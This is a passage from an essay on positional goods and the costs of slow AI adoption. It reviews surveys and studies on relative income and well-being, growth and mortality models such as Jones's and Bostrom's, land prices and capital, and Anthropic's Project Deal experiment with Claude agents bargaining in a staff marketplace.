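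The averages combine students who cared almost entirely about position with students who hardly cared about it. In the income questions, 31 per cent chose society B every time, even when the grandchild earned 200,000 there. At that income, the grandchild earns five sixths of the average in both societies but a third less in B than in A, so a concern for income as a proportion of the average can't explain the choice. These students may have cared about the gap in colones, which is smaller in B, or they may have repeated the same answer to avoid doing the arithmetic. When Alpizar and colleagues removed everyone who had given the same answer for all goods, average g rose to 0.63 for housing and fell to 0.38 for vacation and insurance.

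They also pointed out that a questionnaire makes every good equally visible. Students who read that other people have more insurance will take it into account, but in ordinary life they would never find out. The figure for insurance is therefore probably too high.

Other surveys agree more on which goods are most positional than on how positional each one is. In *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?*, Martinsson, Johansson-Stenman and Carlsson (2003) used the same kind of method on a representative sample in Sweden. They found that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety may not have been positional at all. Drivers get a car and its safety in the same purchase, but they apparently compare only the car with their neighbours'.

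*Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, a second survey by Solnick and Hemenway (2005), found that health and safety were among the least positional items, according to the main results quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*. Respondents also cared more about their relative share of good things, such as restaurant meals, than of bad things, such as unpleasant dental work. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France with mostly similar results.

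The largest of these surveys is German. In December 2022, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 adults whether they would rather have €3,000 a month when others have €2,000, or €4,000 when others have €6,000. The lower income that put them ahead of others was chosen by 32.8 per cent. The share who chose to be ahead was 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt.

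The Costa Rican formula puts these answers on one scale. Preferring to be ahead implies a g above about 0.26 in the German question and above a third in the American one. In Costa Rica, 52 per cent of students had a g above 0.25 for income, so the Germans look much less concerned with position than the Americans or the Costa Ricans. But the Germans could also answer that they had no preference, which the Costa Rican students could not. Answers about vacation vary even more. About half of the Costa Rican students cared enough about relative vacation to prefer the smaller amount in the American question, where only 20 per cent of the Americans did. Results like these are good enough for ranking ends, but not for establishing that a particular end is, for instance, 41 per cent positional.

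To test whether such answers reflect comparison, Behringer and colleagues also asked people how often they compare themselves with others. For every item except debt, those who did so more often were more likely to choose being ahead. For leisure, the link was weak and disappeared after the researchers controlled for other attitudes. People who believed that hard work is rewarded were more likely to choose the world in which everyone works longer hours but they work less than others. They may have chosen it because they wanted to work more, not because they wanted more leisure than others.

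Children's intelligence was the only item in the German survey for which more people chose to be ahead of others than chose the higher absolute level. One explanation, from Bogaerts and Pandelaere's *Less is more* (2013), is that people care more about position when they need a comparison to judge an outcome. Most parents know whether a week's holiday was enough, but an IQ score means little without other people's scores. Parents may also want their children to be able to compete for school places and jobs. The surveys cannot separate these motives, and a parent who chose the relative advantage may not care about outshining other families.

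### What people buy and what their neighbours earn

Evidence from behaviour doesn't depend on how people imagine a hypothetical world. In 1949 the American economist James Duesenberry used relative concerns to explain a puzzle about saving. At any given time, richer households save a larger share of their income than poorer ones, yet the share that the whole country saves had not risen as the country grew richer. His *relative income hypothesis* was that the share a household saves depends on its place in the income distribution. If every income doubles, nobody's place changes, so nobody saves a larger share. The hypothesis also implies that if Paul's income stays the same while his neighbours' incomes rise, he will save less of it than before, although he can afford exactly what he could last year.

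Later economists found that the puzzle could also be explained if people base their spending on the income they expect over many years. So the saving figures alone do not show that people compare themselves with others. Evidence on which goods people buy is more direct. In *A Test of Conspicuous Consumption*, Heffetz (2011) surveyed Americans about how quickly they would notice another household's spending on different things. Cars, clothing, jewellery and cigarettes ranked near the top, while insurance and underwear ranked near the bottom. If people spend partly to be seen, spending on more visible goods should rise faster as income grows. Heffetz tested this by comparing the ranking with each good's income elasticity, which measures that rate. Visibility predicted up to a third of the differences in elasticity between goods, which is a lot for one characteristic. But most of the variation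 has other causes, and a visible good can also be a luxury for reasons unrelated to status.

The Dutch Postcode Lottery provides cleaner evidence because it picks winners at random. Every week it draws a postcode and gives money to everyone there who bought a ticket, and a new BMW to one of them. In a 2011 study, Peter Kuhn and three colleagues compared households near the winners with households elsewhere. People without tickets who lived next door to winners had more cars than other people without tickets, probably because of the winnings next door. The researchers found no clear effect on anybody's happiness, however, so the extra cars don't prove that the winners' neighbours felt worse off.

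The lottery result fits Frank's account of spending that spreads from household to household, but it is hard to reconcile with *Conspicuous Consumption and Race*. *Conspicuous Consumption and Race* finds that Black and Hispanic households in the US spend a larger share of their budgets on clothes, jewellery and cars than comparable white households do. It proposes that people buy these visible goods to show that they are richer than others might assume, and so need to spend less on them when their group is richer. The data support that prediction for each racial group. By this account, a household should cut back on cars when its neighbours grow richer, but the neighbours of Dutch lottery winners had more cars. Perhaps a new BMW next door affects people's spending differently from their group's long-standing reputation.

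In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer matched Americans' reported happiness with average earnings in their areas. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal fall in one's own income. The link was stronger for people who saw more of their neighbours. Luttmer could not randomly assign people to neighbourhoods, so other differences between areas, such as higher house prices in better-paid areas, may explain part of the result.

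A change in Norway avoids that problem. Norwegian tax records had long been public, but few people looked up what their neighbours earned until 2001, when the records became easy to search online. This didn't change anyone's income, so if income mattered only for what it buys, the gap in happiness between rich and poor should have stayed the same. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found in a 2020 article that the gap in happiness grew by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent.

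The Norwegian result distinguishes two penalties for restraint. If Paul minds only that Ines has grown richer than he has, tax records that are hard to search protect him by making him less likely to find out. But if she uses the money to outbid him for a house, privacy doesn't help him. Hiding incomes can therefore reduce the harm from comparative goods, but it does not change the competition for fixed-supply goods.

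Falling behind may also make people perform worse. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) reports that professional sports players with below-average pay perform worse as the gap grows. If something similar happens in other jobs, people who fall behind could become discouraged and fall further. But clubs also pay players according to how well they play, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

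### The Easterlin paradox

Economic growth is the largest available test of how much relative income matters. Suppose a person's happiness depends on income x and the average income m as follows:

A · log(x) + R · log(x / m)

A measures how much absolute income matters, and R measures how much relative income matters. The equation is the Costa Rican formula in logarithms, with g equal to R / (A + R). When two people in the same country have different incomes, both terms are higher for the richer person, so the difference in happiness depends on A + R. When everyone's income grows in the same proportion, x / m does not change, so the gain in happiness depends only on A.

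In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness in the United States had not risen with average income. Comparison between people would explain this finding, known as the *Easterlin paradox*. In the formula, A would be about zero and g about one, so growth would not raise average happiness. Luttmer's finding about neighbours also implies a g close to one.

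The data might have another explanation. Alpizar and colleagues cite critics who argue that people answer happiness questions relative to a norm, and that the norm may rise with income. Someone who reports being "very happy" in a rich country may then be happier than someone who gives the same answer in a poor one, and the survey would not show the difference.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the facts themselves in 2008. With data from many more countries than Easterlin had in 1974, they found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as within them, which would make R, and so g, close to zero. They also found rising satisfaction in Japan, formerly a standard example of the paradox, once they allowed for changes in the survey's wording, though the United States remained an exception.

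Easterlin replied that the paradox concerns long periods. Happiness rises and falls with income in booms and recessions, but he and Kelsey O'Connor argued that over ten years or more, happiness does not rise faster in countries whose economies grow faster. Their most striking case is China, where average life satisfaction was no higher in 2010 than in 1990, although incomes had grown at least fourfold. Easterlin attributed much of this to mass unemployment and the loss of guaranteed jobs and health care. If he is right, growth failed to make people in China happier largely because they lost absolute goods that income does not measure, so the case is weaker evidence about the effects of comparison.

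A 2021 study by Matthew Killingsworth often comes up in this dispute. It analysed more than a million reports of how working Americans felt at random moments, and found that well-being kept rising with income well above $75,000, where an earlier study had found a plateau. This shows that high earners still gain from earning more, which is a different question from whether they gain from the money or from being ahead. The study can't answer the second question because everyone in it lived in one country, where a person with more money nearly always has a higher rank too.

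Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, address this difficulty. Within a country, income and income rank have an average correlation of 0.97, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. Pooling people from many countries lowers the correlation to 0.50, because an income near the top in a poor country may be near the bottom in a rich one. Using polls of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries, they tested which better predicts how people rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. When the model included both, moving from the bottom of a country's income distribution to the top was associated with a rise of 0.97 points, and absolute income had no statistically significant effect.

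Several details weaken this apparently strong support for Easterlin. The model also controls for each country's health spending, unemployment rate and other national conditions. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues left these out, absolute income became significant, probably because money helps people partly through hospitals, roads and other services that rich countries can afford. Even in the full model, the estimate for absolute income is so imprecise that a sixfold rise in income could bring a gain of nearly half a point, as much as moving halfway up the income distribution. And when the researchers adjusted income for household size, rank no longer had a significant effect. They suggest that this is because people compare the incomes they can see, which are not adjusted for the number of children at home. But adjusted income better measures what each person can afford, so the result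 may also mean that the effect of rank is fragile.

The Norwegian records make a g of zero unlikely, and the differences between rich and poor countries make a g of one unlikely. Estimates from surveys of hypothetical choices fall in between.

The link with rank can be used to estimate roughly how much someone loses by holding back from AI. Suppose Paul's income stays the same while AI agents raise other people's, and he slips from the middle of the distribution to a quarter of the way up. If the link is causal, he loses about 0.24 points on the scale, roughly two fifths of the difference between being unemployed and having a full-time job. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues warn that their data cannot establish cause, since happier people may also later earn more.

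Relative standing may also matter between countries. According to *Relative Income and Subjective Wellbeing* (2018), people compare their country with others, so well-being rises where income grows faster than elsewhere and suffers in countries that lag behind. Adopting AI slowly could therefore harm well-being in a country even if its citizens' standing relative to one another stayed the same.

### Being overtaken or being left far behind

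If people care only about their rank, as one of Hopkins's two assumptions holds, Paul's loss stops once Ines has overtaken him. Under the other assumption, people also care how far they are from others, so his loss keeps growing if she pulls further ahead.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested this with a formula that can give more weight to incomes close to a person's own, more weight to distant ones, or the same weight to all. Equal weights, which amount to pure rank, fitted best in 79 of 88 countries in the latest survey and 81 of 88 in the one before. *No meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (Sommet, Fillon, Rudmann and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 studies covering more than 11 million people and found that people in more unequal places are no less happy on the whole. This indirectly supports the idea that people care about rank, because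 inequality can widen without changing anybody's rank, but one would expect the same result if people did not compare incomes at all.

Fonseca and Moro-Egido (2025), in *The Role of Proximity in Social Income Dynamic Comparisons*, found the opposite pattern. Richer peers lower people's well-being, and overtaking someone who used to be richer raises it, but the effects are significant only when the income differences are substantial. By that account, Paul would hardly notice if Ines moved slightly ahead of him but would mind if she moved far ahead.

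The rank result comes from a much larger sample, but it measures rank within a whole country. Most people have only a vague idea of where they stand nationally and know much more about how they compare with colleagues and friends. The size of the gap could matter within those smaller groups without showing up in national data, so it is unclear whether a large lead in AI does more psychological harm than a small one. The gap certainly matters in an auction, where a rival with much more to spend can keep outbidding Paul.

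### Does wealth make position matter more?

If Hirsch was right that people turn to positional goods as they grow richer, restraint will become more costly with economic growth.

In *On relative income and life satisfaction*, Graafland (2025) tested the prediction in 101 countries and found the reverse. Life satisfaction depends less on relative income and more on absolute income in rich countries than in poor ones. The result held when Graafland split the countries into four income groups and measured relative income in other ways. Relative income also mattered less in countries with more trust between people, and it mattered more in unequal countries.

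The other evidence is mixed. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues first report that the effect of rank is larger in lower-income countries, then describe it in their discussion as somewhat smaller there, so their article is not clear evidence either way. In Costa Rica, students with richer parents cared less about relative income, although Alpizar and colleagues suggest that rich families may compare themselves with other rich families rather than with the average. In Germany, people satisfied with their income were slightly more likely to choose being ahead of others over having a larger sum, as Hirsch would have expected. People who are short of money may prefer the larger sum because they need it.

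None of this directly tests Hirsch's argument about fixed supply. Well-off families may, as he argued, spend a larger share of their money than poor families on competing for houses by the sea, even if they compare themselves with their neighbours less. But if such competition had become central to life in rich countries, relative income should matter more there, because it decides who gets the houses. Graafland's result therefore counts against Hirsch on either definition, though not conclusively. Life satisfaction also depends on things like marriage and the weather, and a comparison with national income is a poor measure of who can outbid whom in a particular town.

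Differences in culture seem at least as important as wealth. In data from Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, the gap in life evaluation between the bottom and the top of the income distribution is 1.69 points in the country with the least civic engagement (a measure of volunteering and helping others) and 0.34 points in the country with the most. The gap is three times as large in the most materialistic country as in the least. Countries that differ in volunteering also differ in many other ways, so a government could not count on reducing status rivalry by encouraging people to volunteer. But the range suggests that human nature does not fix how much people suffer from comparison.

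### Ten ends compared

The table sorts ten common ends by the three senses of "positional". The entries on comparison follow the surveys where the surveys cover that end. The others, including those for partners, political power and top jobs, are judgments based on how people obtain each good.

| End | Comparative good? | Fixed-supply good? | Competitive means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | Yes | No | Yes, in any auction |
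| Cars and clothes | Yes | No | Sometimes, as at an interview |
| A well-placed house | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, for school places |
| A desirable partner | Partly | Yes | No, but attractiveness is |
| A top job | Partly | Yes | Yes, for the next job |
| Political power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Partly | Only at elite institutions | Yes |
| Safety | Little | No | Rarely |
| Leisure | Little | Only in uncrowded places | No |
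| Health | Little | Rarely, as with donor organs | Yes |

Political power is the clearest example of a positional good. A parliament has a fixed number of seats, and a voter's influence shrinks as others gain more. People in office can also gain further power by setting the agenda and attracting money. A party that deliberates slowly while its rivals use AI agents to write speeches and contact voters could lose influence even if it works just as it did before.

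Competition for partners depends more on fixed supply than on comparison, because a person whom two people love cannot be duplicated. This competition gives Solnick and Hemenway's respondents a practical reason to care about their relative attractiveness, as they did a great deal. Frank offers a deeper, evolutionary reason. Natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal has compared with others, so it favours traits that bring a relative advantage. In a famine there was usually some food, and it went to those who had more than others, so Frank argues that people who cared about relative resources were more likely to survive. This would explain why such concerns are common, but it also implies that people should care strongly about their relative food and safety, and the surveys find little concern about relative safety.

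Safety depends partly on relative standing. A heavier car protects the people inside it in a crash, but makes the crash worse for people in a lighter one. A driver who keeps a small car while everyone else buys a large one is therefore in more danger than before, even if they never compare cars with anybody. Similarly, a better lock on one house may lead a burglar to choose a neighbour's house instead.

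For most people surveyed, leisure is one of the least positional ends, but people give it up to compete for other things. If Ines's agent does her paperwork and she uses the free hours to work towards a promotion, Paul may have to work evenings to keep up with her. He would enjoy his free time as much as before, but he would have less of it. People who are willing to forgo the promotion avoid this pressure.

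In education, holding back from AI mainly threatens the part of its value that depends on relative standing. A student who works without an AI tutor still learns, and may even understand more, but could rank lower on the measures employers see.

Health is an absolute end for most people, who rarely judge it by comparing themselves with others. Brighouse and Swift noted that it is also a means of competing. Suppose Paul is applying for a job that involves long hours at a desk. The other applicants' AI agents find them a better treatment for back pain, while Paul keeps to the treatment he has. His back is no worse than before, so in terms of health he has only forgone a gain, but his chances of getting the job have fallen. How much that matters to him depends on whether he wants a healthy back to compete for the job or for other reasons, such as gardening.

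## What does slow deliberation cost when a good is absolute?

Paul's back kept hurting as long as he stayed on the old treatment. Waiting harms people in ways like this even if they never compare themselves with anybody. They go without improvements for a while, and some die before the improvements arrive. They also have to buy food and housing in the same markets as people who have grown richer.

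### Arriving five years late

Suppose a group takes L years longer than the leaders to adopt each new technology, but otherwise follows the same path. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, the group has

e^(−gL)

of what the leaders have, where e is about 2.718. The US economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years. At that rate, a group five years behind has 90 per cent of the leaders' consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a case in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. The same five years would then leave the group with 61 per cent.

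But the group is still getting richer. Ten years after growth speeds up, the leaders' consumption is 2.7 times its starting level, and the group's is 1.65 times its own.

How much wellbeing the group loses depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model is

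7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and zero means being dead. An average American now scores 6, and no amount of consumption can bring the score up to 7. Jones chose the constant so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, in line with typical American estimates. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5.

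Jones's formulas give these results for a five-year lag at 10 per cent growth:

| γ | Wellbeing below the leaders' after 10 years | After 30 years | Total loss over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 5% | 2% | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 4% | 0.5% | 0.8 years |

The last column converts the whole loss into years of life at today's American standard. When γ is 2, getting rich five years late is about as bad as losing ten months of life. Over the 40 years, the group spends five more years than the leaders at today's standard and five fewer at the highest standard the leaders reach. A year at that highest standard is only about a sixth better than a year at today's, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more.

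Poorer people lose more by waiting. With the same γ of 2, someone who starts on half the American average loses about two years instead of ten months.

The results also assume that each increase in consumption will keep adding less value than the last, as it does now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned this assumption in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but added that future technology might turn resources into wellbeing in new ways, for example by greatly expanding people's mental capacities. If it did, we would lose more by starting late than the table suggests.

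A lag might not stay at five years either. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with the economist Philip Trammell, discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that if humans keep making the decisions, they will hold the economy back and prevent the great acceleration in growth. Suppose a restrained country keeps growing at 2 per cent a year while its rivals grow at 10 per cent. After 30 years its consumption is 1.8 times what it started with, but only 9 per cent of theirs. With a γ of 2, its people's wellbeing is about 7 per cent below their rivals', which is a modest loss for a country so far behind, provided that its rivals leave it alone.

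### People who die in the meantime

The lag formula assumes that everyone lives long enough to catch up. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, about 173,000 a day, and expect the number to rise as the world's population ages. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and diabetes, caused 74 per cent of deaths in 2023, according to World Health Organization estimates in *Public health round-up*.

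If a new treatment could prevent one death in ten and the world took five years to adopt it, about 32 million people would die who might have lived. They would die even if every country waited together.

Jones reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for 10 per cent growth. If each year of using the AI carries a 1 per cent risk and γ is 1, the best total risk is one in three, in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, the best total risk is only 4 per cent. But when AI also lengthens lives, Jones finds that much larger risks can be worth taking, because added years do not lose their value as added consumption does. A rich society therefore has little reason to hurry for the sake of comfort, but a much stronger reason to hurry for the sake of medicine.

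In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated a far larger loss, the number of people who will never exist if humanity is slow to settle other stars. He assumed that about ten billion people could live around each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of space that contains our galaxy. On that assumption, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost with every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the cost of delay sounds like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of that length to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

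Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) adds that the value of speed depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, bringing all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's standard with one at the final standard. If progress itself brings the end, for instance through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its invention, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year and would gain from delay. Even when advancing progress is beneficial, according to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the benefit does not grow with the length of humanity's future, so it rarely competes with that of reducing extinction risk.

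These arguments for patience give weight to people who do not exist yet. On a *person-affecting* view, which considers only people who are alive now or will exist anyway, extinction and ageing are both bad because they cut lives short. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what this view implies for AI that far surpasses humans. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

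His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would give them 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

A society could also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying in the meantime. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

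(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. A society that starts with a 50 per cent risk should wait about nine years, and one that starts with 20 per cent should wait eight months.

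In the model, a risk of nearly one in five is acceptable largely because success would bring 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to fall to 6 per cent, which would take almost 20 years from a starting point of 50 per cent. Bostrom also mostly recommends short delays in his more elaborate versions, which account for impatience, dislike of risk and safety tests. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that any delay should preferably come once the system exists and researchers can study it directly.

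The mathematician Olle Häggström found the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it ignores future generations, whom many living people care about, and that most people would never accept such a gamble in return for a very long life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. The surgery comparison is weak on this point, because a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone.

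Several online commenters on the paper raised related objections, including that people want the world to carry on after they die. Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a complicated ethics, though a part worth working out separately. He also argued that although people's concern for their children favours waiting, their concern for their parents favours speed. In a preface, he warned that the best timing overall depends on important factors that the paper leaves out.

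The number of people who die each day also overstates the deaths caused by a day of delay, which include only those the technology would have prevented, and only if it works. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from systems just short of superintelligence to reach people slowly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread. Delay does lead to deaths, but 173,000 a day is an upper limit.

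### Quick cures and slow choices

Some commenters on Bostrom's paper asked why it gave so little attention to other ways of extending life. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer for superintelligence. His formula suggests that if medicine cut the yearly death rate by 90 per cent, the risk at which it is best to launch would fall from about 19 per cent to under 2 per cent. A society that started with a 50 per cent risk should then wait about 32 years instead of nine.

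Bostrom gives a similar example. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, they could put off superintelligence for 50 years with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring today. The effect is smaller in his fuller model, which discounts the future by 3 per cent a year and assumes that most safety progress comes soon after the system exists.

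A society can therefore decide quickly about *means* while taking its time over *ends*. Approving a heart drug or installing cleaner boilers is mostly a decision about means, because nearly everybody already wants a healthy heart and a warm house. Whether people should live for centuries, or alter their minds and bodies beyond recognition, is a question about ends. A country could adopt the drug this year and spend 40 years discussing those larger questions. Slow decisions about means cause most of the avoidable deaths. Adopting cures quickly also helps the longer discussion, because more of the people who began it survive to see its outcome.

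Means and ends are sometimes hard to separate. A drug that stopped ageing would change when people retire, have children and inherit, so approving it would settle part of the larger question. But a person can usually stop taking a drug, and a country can allow it without making anyone take it. Slow deliberation is better suited to decisions that are hard to reverse or that bind people who disagree.

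The separation would also fail if only superintelligence could produce the cures. People would then have to choose between dying of old diseases and launching a system before deciding what they wanted from it. Bostrom thinks earlier or more specialised AI might deliver some of the medical gains, though he considers this more likely if superintelligence is still decades away.

Slow deliberation also harms some members of a group more than others. In Bostrom's basic model, someone with a life expectancy of ten more years should favour a launch once the risk falls to 48 per cent, while someone with 60 more years should wait until it reaches 13 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first person would wait about four months and the second almost 13 years. A council of healthy 30-year-olds might therefore sincerely see no need to hurry.

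### When others bid up the price of land

Absolute goods take resources to make, and people who compete for position may want the same resources. A household that earns €40,000 a year and doesn't use AI agents might pay €12,000 to lease the site its house stands on, €6,000 for food and €22,000 for everything else. If everyone else's income triples and they keep spending the same share of it on sites, the leases triple in price too, because nobody can create more well-placed land.

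The household's site now costs €36,000, which would leave only €4,000, too little for food. The household moves to a site further out, which used to cost €4,000 and now costs €12,000, so it pays the same as before but lives somewhere worse. If farmers' costs haven't changed, its food still costs €6,000, because richer neighbours do not eat three times as much. The household can therefore still buy the same food, even though restraint has left it with a worse site.

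Food is not completely protected from rising prices, however, because farms also use land and energy. Suppose these make up a fifth of the cost of food and triple in price. The household's food bill rises to €8,400, which is unpleasant but affordable. If automation also halves the other costs of producing food, the bill falls back to €6,000. The price of an absolute good therefore depends on whether automation lowers its production costs faster than rivals bid up the scarce inputs it needs.

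If the others kept getting richer and the household never did, food would eventually take its entire income. Even with the other costs halved, this would happen once land and energy cost about 31 times as much as at the start, which would take about 34 years if their prices rose by 10 per cent a year. But farmers would economise on land long before then, and companies can build more power stations and data centres. The greater danger is probably a shorter period in which demand for electricity or computing power rises faster than companies can expand supply, and people on flat incomes pay more for heating.

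A household whose income merely lags five years behind is much safer. Once its income starts to grow, it rises as fast as the price of land, so the household falls no further behind. Owning the site would help even more, because an owner keeps the house when prices triple and can sell it for three times as much.

Owners are safe only while the law protects their property. A group with a tenth of its neighbours' resources may be unable to defend its land or prevent a change in the law. One commenter objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the most powerful AI. Another answered that nobody has an economic reason to enslave people once machines do everything better. But that would also remove an economic reason to treat people well. A cautious group could lose even its most basic comforts by falling too far behind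 in power. This is the most serious way absolute ends could depend on position.

### Wages, capital and the cost of staying slow

The household in the example lived on wages, and AI may change what wages are worth compared with *capital*, meaning machines, buildings, software and the shares that give people a claim on them. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital and labour used to make each other more valuable. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, extra hammers lose value and labour gains it, so even people who owned nothing benefited as others accumulated capital. If AI can replace labour completely, extra capital no longer requires more workers. The people who own and save the most could then grow richer relative to everyone else for generations, a problem for which Trammell and Patel see no obvious solution.

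Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies with evidence on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative price changes. Capital's share of income grows as capital accumulates only if this elasticity is above one, and most estimates put it well below one. But these estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people to run them, so while they are good evidence about partial automation, they are weak evidence about an economy that could run without workers.

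If Trammell and Patel are right, a wage-earner could become unable to afford even food. The loss would come mainly from having no capital, since using an AI agent for every household decision would not bring the wages back. A family can hold back from using AI in its own decisions, taking as long as it likes to choose a house, and still own shares in companies that use AI.

Suppose €12,000 of the household's original €40,000 had come from shares, and this income tripled along with everyone else's. The household would have gained €24,000, exactly enough to stay on its old site without cutting other spending. This protection works only if ordinary savers can buy the right shares. In the Forethought interview, Trammell argues that the privatisation of returns is already concentrating wealth. Many households also have no savings to invest.

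Governments could share some of the gains with people who own little. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting, where the best rate depends on how much people care about the future compared with the present. They also assess taxes on computing power, sovereign wealth funds and agreements to share windfall profits. Whether the owners of capital would allow such measures is a political question, but protecting absolute goods need not cost them much. If the household has 99 neighbours whose incomes have tripled, they could cover the €2,400 rise in its food bill for about €24 each. For about €240 each they could also pay the extra rent on its old site, but one of them would then have to live further from the sea.

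## Do faster or stronger AI agents win more in markets?

In the contest model, Ines's agent had a tenfold advantage, a figure chosen only for illustration. Since late 2025, researchers have begun to measure what AI agents gain for their owners. Stronger agents, meaning those that bargain better than their rivals, have gained more in several kinds of market, but agents that only answer sooner seem to do so only under certain rules.

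### A second-hand market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that the company held among its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine volunteers each received $100 to spend. In interviews of less than ten minutes, they told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. AI agents then did all the haggling on the office messaging system without consulting the volunteers. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers later met to exchange the goods.

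Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though only one counted. In two versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers didn't know which model they had. The same goods were on offer each time, so Anthropic could compare an item's price across versions. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

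On average, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so each effect is roughly an eighth of the price. Adding the two effects together gives the change in price compared with a deal between two Haiku agents:

| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller has Haiku** | 0 | −$2.45 |
| **Seller has Opus** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

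Someone who keeps Haiku while everyone else upgrades pays $2.68 more when buying and gets $2.45 less when selling. This penalty goes to the other party to the deal, not to a rival bidder. If everyone upgrades, prices end up within 23 cents of where they started, much as Ines and Paul returned to even odds once both had agents.

The sum is valid only if a strong seller gains the same amount against any buyer, and the gain may be larger against a weak one. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers, but $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different goods, so part of the $5.55 difference may come from the goods rather than the haggling.

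A deal usually benefits both sides, but its price is zero-sum because every dollar the seller gains comes from the buyer. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in five or six. If those extra deals would not have happened otherwise, stronger agents created value for both sides. But Opus agents may also have made some sales that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

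Anthropic's totals don't suggest that strong agents increased trade overall. The four markets produced 782 deals. The one that counted, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186, while the other three averaged 199. One market is weak evidence, but the extra deals made by people with Opus could well have come at the expense of people with Haiku.

People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily have arisen by chance, but the sample is too small to show that people were equally satisfied with both. Still, the results suggest that people can lose money to a better agent without feeling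 cheated, which makes it harder for them to decide whether to upgrade.

Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

The volunteers in *Project Deal* were colleagues at an AI company, and some asked their agents to be nice. Markets full of strangers and businesses may be harsher. The system gave agents their turns at random, so faster agents had no advantage. Nobody haggled in person, so the experiment is good evidence about weak agents but not about people who decline to use an agent.

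### Bargaining without a rival

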